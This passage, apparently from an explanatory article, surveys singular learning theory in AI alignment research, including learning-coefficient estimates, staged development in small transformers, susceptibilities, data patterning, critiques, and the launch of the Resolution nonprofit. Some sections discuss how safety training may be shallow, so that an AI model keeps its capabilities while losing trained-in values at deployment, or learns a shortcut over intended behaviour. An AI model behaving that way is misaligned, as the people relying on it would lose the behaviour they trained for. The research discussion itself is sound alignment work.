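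$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}Wx+b).$$

Only one of the six inputs is nonzero at a time. Each input corresponds to a column of $W$, an arrow in the plane, and good solutions spread the arrows evenly. In the 6-gon, the arrows point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon, five arrows form a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input.

The coefficients of these two solutions come from counting. The network has 18 parameters, twelve in $W$ and six in $b$. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so 17 parameters matter in the 6-gon and $\lambda=8.5$. The 5-gon leaves three more free, the two coordinates of the unused arrow and its bias, so $\lambda=7$. Its loss is higher, at 0.06874 against 0.04819. Setting the difference in loss against the difference in complexity, as in the free energy formula, gives

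$$0.02055\,n = 1.5\log n,$$

which puts the switch from pentagon to hexagon near $n=445$. The formula's constant terms, which differ by about 2.75 between the two solutions, move it to about 600. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different dataset sizes and found the switch close to there. The prediction is good, but it would have been out by a quarter without the constants, which are much harder to obtain for a large network.

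They also trained the network in the ordinary way. The loss alternated between plateaus and sudden drops, and the plateaus matched known polygons. At each drop the estimated $\lambda$ jumped up, a pattern they called "opposing staircases". They proposed that every such jump in training has a Bayesian phase transition "standing behind it".

The evidence for this second claim is weaker. Research on deep linear networks had already suggested that gradient descent learns simple solutions first and moves to complicated ones as needed. The staircases fit that account just as well, and it doesn't involve the posterior.

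### Stages in a small language model

A harder test was to find stages that nobody had built into the example. For *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues trained a language model with about three million parameters. It was a transformer, the kind of network behind modern chatbots, but it had only two layers. Both consisted of attention heads, which let the model use earlier words to predict the next one. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

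They estimated the LLC at many points in training, smoothed the curve and marked where it levelled off. These plateaus divided the run into five stages. Then they looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure. In the first stage, the model learned which word tends to follow which. In the second, it began to use the positions of words and learned longer common phrases.

An induction circuit, which lets a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, formed during the third and fourth stages. If "Daniel Murfet" has already appeared, for example, the circuit raises the probability of "Murfet" the next time "Daniel" appears. In the third stage, some attention heads began marking each word with the one before it. In the fourth, other heads learned to find a word marked "Daniel" and copy it. At that point the model became clearly better at using earlier text to predict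 later text.

Hoogland and colleagues repeated the exercise with a transformer of about 50,000 parameters on a simpler task. Each prompt was a list of inputs and noisy outputs from a hidden linear rule, and the model had to predict the next output. It first learned to make the best guess possible without using the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kind of data it saw in training. Runs from other random starting points went through similar stages. Measures of ordinary curvature didn't show the boundaries between stages clearly, because they can't distinguish a very flat direction from a completely flat one.

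The results are encouraging, but the test was lenient. The researchers set the stage boundaries using only the LLC, but they could then search many measurements for a matching change, and they found a clear one for most stages. The induction circuit is the most convincing case, because other researchers had described it in 2022 using different methods. Filan pointed out that the stages are also slightly visible in the loss curve. Murfet agreed, but said that a story about those little bumps would have felt like "tea leaf reading" without the other evidence.

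The stages also differed from what the 2023 proposal had led readers to expect. Some took many training steps, and the LLC sometimes fell, whereas the simple trade-off between loss and complexity mainly explains increases. Timaeus began using the term "developmental stages" instead of "phase transitions", but still concluded that enough important structure forms in stages to make the approach worthwhile.

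### Bayesian theory and actual training

In his introductory post, Hoogland had named the gap between Bayesian inference and gradient descent as his biggest source of doubt. Murfet told AXRP that he didn't expect a proof to close the gap soon, but that the LLC is useful anyway. The LLC measures how perturbing the weights affects the loss, which is meaningful however the weights were found. If it keeps changing when other methods show new structure, people will have reason to trust it without a proof.

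This is a fair defence of the LLC as a measuring instrument, but it doesn't help with predictions about which solution training will reach, because those require the posterior and gradient descent to agree. They agree in the toy model, which is only one small case.

The other gap is between infinite data and real datasets. Murfet regarded this as a question for experiment, and noted that the free energy formula had worked in the toy model with only hundreds of samples. But according to a later post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, the formula's error at finite data could grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The toy model had only 18 parameters, so its success doesn't rule out large errors in larger models.

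### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse, an alignment researcher who had been at the Berkeley summit, objected to the claim that SLT explains why networks do well on new data. A network with 500,000 parameters can fit 50,000 images in a huge number of ways, most of which would fail on new images, yet training finds one that succeeds. LessWrong readers had learned that the posterior gives more weight to solutions with a low $\lambda$, and that these generalise because a low $\lambda$ means a simple function. Skalse denied that a low $\lambda$ means a simple function. He didn't much mind the Bayesian assumption, since he thought gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling in practice.

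He gave the example of a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials:

$$f(x)=\theta_1x^4+\theta_2\theta_3x^3+\theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2+\theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x+\theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

Given the single data point $(1,1)$, the natural guess is the constant function $f(x)=1$. Skalse argued that $x^4$ has the lower $\lambda$ because it leaves more parameters free, and that the model would therefore tend to learn the more complicated function.

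The example doesn't quite work as stated. If the inputs vary enough to fix every coefficient of the polynomial, $\lambda$ is $5/2$ for both functions, and only the much smaller $\log\log n$ term favors $x^4$. Using the model $f(x)=ax^4+b^3$ instead fixes this. If the true function is $x^4$, the excess loss near the solution behaves like $(a-1)^2+b^6$, so $\lambda=\frac12+\frac16=\frac23$. If the true function is the constant 1, then $b$ is near 1, where $b^3$ is approximately linear, and $\lambda=1$. By this measure, $x^4$ is the simpler function. Skalse is therefore right that $\lambda$ depends on how a model encodes its functions and need not match anyone's idea of simplicity.

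Murfet accepted this in the comments. He said that Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is meant to describe the function itself, whereas $\lambda$ describes how hard it is to refine a nearly correct parameter within a particular model. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with so many parameters can generalise at all, but said it was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on the data people care about. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism, and edited the post to direct readers to Murfet's comment.

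Carroll and Hoogland defended more of the original account. Carroll called the polynomial example pathological and expected $\lambda$ to track simplicity reasonably well in real networks. Hoogland argued that the relevant quantity is the difference in $\lambda$ between solutions of the same network, and that simpler functions leave a network more local freedom. Skalse agreed that this is probably true of neural networks, but said it is an extra assumption that doesn't follow from Watanabe's theorems.

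Murfet also acknowledged that some of the LessWrong posts had encouraged readers to expect too much. He had met people at Berkeley who believed that SLT had solved the second question. He wrote that, for the time being, he saw its value in studying phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse did not dispute this, and thought SLT might well help explain sudden changes in training.

### Do phase transitions matter in large models?

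That defence relies heavily on phase transitions, but the loss curves of large models are mostly smooth. Murfet told AXRP that nobody knew whether the idea applied to very large models. He guessed that such a model learns many unrelated things at once. One part may be about to form a new structure while another steadily memorises the names of US presidents, and the total loss keeps falling throughout. A transition would then show up only in some of the weights, or on some kinds of data.

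One can test this by freezing every weight except those in a single attention head, treating that head as its own model, and estimating its LLC. Murfet's group was starting to do this in 2024. It also had preliminary results on GPT-2 Small, which is about 50 times larger than the model in the language experiment, and the stages looked broadly similar.

Opinions differed on whether transitions deserved such a central place. In a comment on the 2023 proposal, the alignment researcher John Wentworth thought it had understated their importance. He argued that people can forecast how a model will develop while it changes slowly between transitions, but that they most need warning of the transitions themselves, because their forecasts fail there.

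Kosoy, whose work had once seemed to Murfet far from SLT, later reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting research programmes in alignment. But she would have focused it on generalisation, with or without phase transitions, because people need to know when a safety method that works in training will keep working elsewhere. She thought it lacked two things. The first was a version of SLT for a learning method that computers can carry out, since exact Bayesian inference is intractable. She suggested looking for a geometric quantity that controls how long a sampler takes to approach the posterior, just as $\lambda$ controls how much data is needed. The second was an account of what makes neural networks different from other singular models. Murfet had acknowledged both gaps in his exchange with Skalse, but he and Kosoy drew different conclusions about what to work on first.

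## From Timaeus to Resolution (2025 to 2026)

In early 2025 Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. By then his case for the theory had shifted. The 2023 plan was mainly about noticing new structures as they form, but in the 2024 interview with AXRP he was more concerned with the training data and which of its patterns a network will keep. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and others, developed the same argument.

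### Deep and shallow patterns

Networks trained separately, at different sizes, often end up with similar internal structures. Their common factor is the data, so Murfet infers that structure in the data largely determines structure in the network. Most alignment methods also work through the data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. Either way, they put new patterns into training and hope that the right structures form.

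Those patterns compete with existing ones. Arithmetic explains many things in the world, so learning it helps a network in many ways. Murfet calls such patterns deep. Reasoning and planning may also be deep, while the behaviour that RLHF adds may be shallower. If so, a large change of circumstances, such as the move from training to deployment, could break the trained-in values but leave the abilities intact. The alignment researcher Nate Soares described this in 2022 as "capabilities generalize further than alignment", and Murfet tends to agree that it is the core technical problem.

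The free energy formula adds another way for training to go wrong. Suppose the intended behaviour fits the data best, but a shortcut fits almost as well and has a lower learning coefficient. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that the posterior prefers the shortcut as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta L},$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ is the shortcut's advantage in $\lambda$ and $\Delta L$ is its disadvantage in loss. With $\Delta\lambda=50$ and $\Delta L=0.001$, for example, the shortcut wins up to about 670,000 samples. Data that specify the right behaviour perfectly might still fail to produce it.

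The formula is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Experiments show that deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first, and the stages in the small language model are consistent with this. Other researchers have found safety fine-tuning easy to undo, which is consistent with it being shallow. Carroll and others also trained small transformers on linear regression and saw gradient descent approach a simple solution before moving to a more complex one, as the formula predicts. In that case, though, the simple solution generalised and the complex one memorised.

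The rest is conjecture. Nobody has shown that planning is a deeper pattern than human values, or that depth in this sense predicts which patterns survive a change of data. Murfet told AXRP that this idea was a motivating story without "a lot of support right now".

Engineers have built today's AI with very little theory, so someone could share the worry and still doubt that theory is the remedy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues respond by comparing AI to the steam engine. Tinkering was enough until people ran engines at extreme pressures and temperatures, and after fatal accidents they needed thermodynamics to make them safe. The analogy is reasonable, but it supports any good theory of deep learning, not SLT in particular. They also concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

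### Would better theory make AI more dangerous?

Murfet thought that whether theoretical work was worth doing depended on what was holding back progress. In the interview, Filan said that if alignment needs theory and capabilities don't, the work is clearly worth doing, and if it's the other way round, the work is harmful. If both need theory, or neither does, he said, one has to compare the rates of progress.

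Murfet thought that capabilities had advanced with essentially no theory, while alignment had so far gained little from experiment. He thought deep learning worked because it was, in a sense, easy, and that its success was a poor reason to expect alignment to be easy too. He said it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that a small number of people thinking hard for a few years could have prevented it. He also warned that a single theoretical result can make a lot of further progress possible at once, so his answer might look foolish within six months.

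### Susceptibilities

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the susceptibility, which measures how strongly a network responds to a small change in the data. Researchers need such a measure to test claims about data and structure. Physicists use the same word for how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field.

The first step is to mix a little of another kind of text, such as computer code, into the training distribution $q$:

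$$q_h=(1-h)\,q+h\,q'.$$

The second is to choose a component $C$, such as an attention head, and let only its weights vary, as when estimating the LLC of a single head. Call the rise in loss $\phi_C$. Its average is closely related to that LLC. The susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes as $h$ increases from zero:

$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial h}\langle\phi_C\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}=-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_C,\Delta L\big),$$

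where $\Delta L$ is the loss on the new text minus the loss on the old.

The covariance makes the method practical because estimating it doesn't require retraining the network. The mixture affects the posterior only through the factor $e^{-n\beta L}$, so differentiating brings down $-n\beta\,\Delta L$ and leaves an average over the original posterior. It's enough to sample weights near the trained ones with SGLD, as for the LLC, and measure how the two quantities vary together.

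The "new text" can be a single token (a word or part of one) in its context. Suppose three sampled versions of a head raise the overall loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "Murfet" after "Daniel", relative to the overall loss, by 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The covariance is about 0.013, so $\chi\approx-0.013$. The changes that damage the head most also make "Murfet" less likely, which suggests that the head normally helps predict it. A positive value suggests that the head suppresses the token. In practice, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average before interpreting the sign.

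They used the three-million-parameter language model from the earlier work on stages, which has 16 attention heads. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections, giving a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the combinations of columns that account for most of the variation.

The first component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it put all the heads of the induction circuit on one side and the remaining heads on the other. The same split appeared in all four networks trained from different random starts. A third component seemed to involve closing brackets, though less clearly.

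The second component is good evidence that susceptibilities pick up real structure, because the induction circuit was already known. But the component accounts for so little of the variation that people might well have overlooked it if they hadn't known what to look for.

### Hundreds of patterns

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They computed responses to 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and linked each token to those with the most similar responses. They found 510 clusters of tokens with many links to each other and few to other tokens.

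The clusters depend on what a token does as well as how it is spelled. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for formatting fall into separate clusters, while the letters h, u and y share a cluster when they are variables after a multiplication sign. To explain this, Gordon and colleagues break the training distribution into patterns and show that a token's susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to those patterns. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. If the model hasn't learned the pattern that distinguishes two tokens, their susceptibilities may also be similar.

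For comparison, they used sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting a network's activity into separate features. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (51%) matched a feature. The comparison is loose because the features came from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Several features can also apply to a token at once, whereas a token can belong to only one cluster.

The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the responses in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, while random sets of tokens did not. But when they searched the larger models from scratch, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. A larger model has presumably learned more patterns, so the method seems to lose detail as models grow. They suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier in higher dimensions. Most of the clusters they describe concern grammar, code and formatting rather than a model's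 values.

### Choosing data to produce a structure

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, turned the question round and asked which data would produce a chosen structure. If $d\mu$ is the change in the measured structure and $dh$ the change in the data, then to a first approximation

$$d\mu=\chi\,dh, \qquad\text{so}\qquad dh=\chi^{\dagger}d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

Here $\chi$ is the whole table of susceptibilities and $\chi^{\dagger}$ is its pseudoinverse. If any change in the data achieves the target, the pseudoinverse gives the smallest such change.

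They first tried this on the induction circuit. They used the second principal component to find the tokens most closely tied to the circuit, then retrained the three-million-parameter model with those tokens weighted at zero, one, two or four times the usual amount. Induction heads hardly formed when the weight was zero. When it was four, they formed earlier and were stronger, and a model often had three of them instead of one or two. This isn't very surprising, because a network is unlikely to learn to continue repeated phrases if training ignores them. Still, the susceptibilities identified the tokens, so nobody had to label them by hand.

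The next experiment, a harder test, trained small transformers to classify whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. The training data left out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as `))((`. A network could therefore get a perfect score on the training data with either the "Nested" rule, which checks the order, or the "Equal-Count" rule, which only compares the totals. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned.

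Since both rules have the same training loss, the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how extra weight on each training string would affect the LLC of each solution. Extra weight on near misses such as `(())))`, a correct string with two closing brackets too many, raised the LLC of Nested. Adding more near misses should therefore push training towards Equal-Count, though one might expect them to teach the stricter rule. All 100 networks they retrained this way learned Equal-Count, and average accuracy on the left-out strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004.

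To push training the other way, Wang and Murfet added strings with almost equal totals, which they expected to raise the LLC of Equal-Count. Average accuracy rose to 0.497. But the LLC fell for both solutions, and further for Nested, so the intervention worked for a different reason than they had expected. They suggest that the linear approximation may break down for changes of this size.

The near-miss result is relevant to the old gap between Bayesian theory and gradient descent, because a calculation about the posterior correctly predicted what ordinary training would do. However, the result comes from one simple task and small models. Wang and Murfet changed the data only at the start of training, and they note that the measurements take a lot of computation and that nobody has yet connected them to safety. The experiments also make the worry about capabilities more concrete, because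 the induction circuit is itself a capability and a method that can deliberately strengthen it would be useful to anyone training a model.

### Larger models and an outside test

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to remove biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (2026) extends susceptibilities to Turing machines, the idealised computers that Murfet had studied in 2018, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies them to networks trained on percolation and granular materials. Researchers have also applied LLC and susceptibility methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with nine billion.

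Nearly all of this depends on SGLD or a similar method. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that SGLD-based estimation has no guarantee that the sampler converges. It gives an algorithm that always finds the exact coefficient, but only for polynomials in two variables.

The most thorough outside test so far comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) studied how the one-billion-parameter Pythia model closes nested brackets, at all 154 saved points in its training. They first identified a circuit using only interventions, such as switching off a component and seeing how the predictions changed. The circuit contained 26 of the model's 144 components, which include its attention heads. They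 then measured the geometry of the loss around every component.

At the end of training, ranking the components by LLC estimates from a different sampler gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation fell to 0.16. They also followed each component through training and compared changes in the curvature of the loss with changes in the component's effect on predictions. The median correlation was 0.51, but much of it came from a trend across the whole model, since comparing a component's curvature with the typical effect of all components gave 0.50.

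The finding about SGLD is more awkward for people who use the theory, because under standard settings the sampler moved each weight by several times its usual size, enough to change the model's predictions. When it was kept close enough to the original weights to prevent this, its samples reflected only the prior. Ji and colleagues therefore measured only in a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same. The loss there was almost exactly bowl-shaped, though very flat in many directions. At one setting, the correction beyond ordinary curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate.

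This weakens the case that the LLC detects something in large models that curvature misses, at least for this model and task. The estimates may still be useful, because some of the local measurements did track what individual components were doing. Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, which rely on similar sampling and so may have the same problem.

A focus period in Sydney in November and December 2025 introduced singular learning theory to a wider group of mathematicians. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to the field for mathematicians, also includes an introduction to the theory.

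### Resolution

On 10 June 2026 Timaeus's team and researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which they later renamed Resolution. Its founders include Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, who did early work on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

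Resolution argues that most safety work at the AI labs is reactive and produces methods that work without showing when they will fail. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, it wants principled reasons to believe that good behaviour in tests will carry over to situations nobody can easily control. Its founders know of no single approach that is very likely to provide these reasons, so they plan to pursue several together.

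SLT is one of them. According to the launch post, the theory might provide "the knobs", meaning when and where to intervene in training, but not the right settings for them. Those would have to come from elsewhere, such as scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. A proof that the best strategies in a debate are safe is of little use if training never reaches them, and learning theory might be able to predict whether it will.

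The founders give practical reasons for a single organisation too. If superintelligence is only a few years away, groups that compare notes every six months will do so only a few times. AI labs may share their strongest models only with outsiders who have good security, which is expensive. Resolution also expects AI to do much of the research, which would take a lot of computing power. It hopes to catch mistakes by checking theory against experiment, but isn't confident that automation will work in time.

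Resolution acknowledges that this plan has a drawback, since experienced alignment researchers are scarce and it will compete with other groups for them. It does not currently plan to recruit people who still need substantial mentoring, although much of the early work on SLT and alignment came from Murfet's master's students.

In a post on launch day, Murfet wrote that "we need the sea to rise faster". He no longer expects to have as much time as Grothendieck's method takes.

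Money is now less of a constraint. Resolution has since received a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which confirmed it six weeks after their first conversation. The base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The total is more than a thousand times what Timaeus started with. The grant supports all of Resolution's research, not only singular learning theory, and includes a small budget for work elsewhere.
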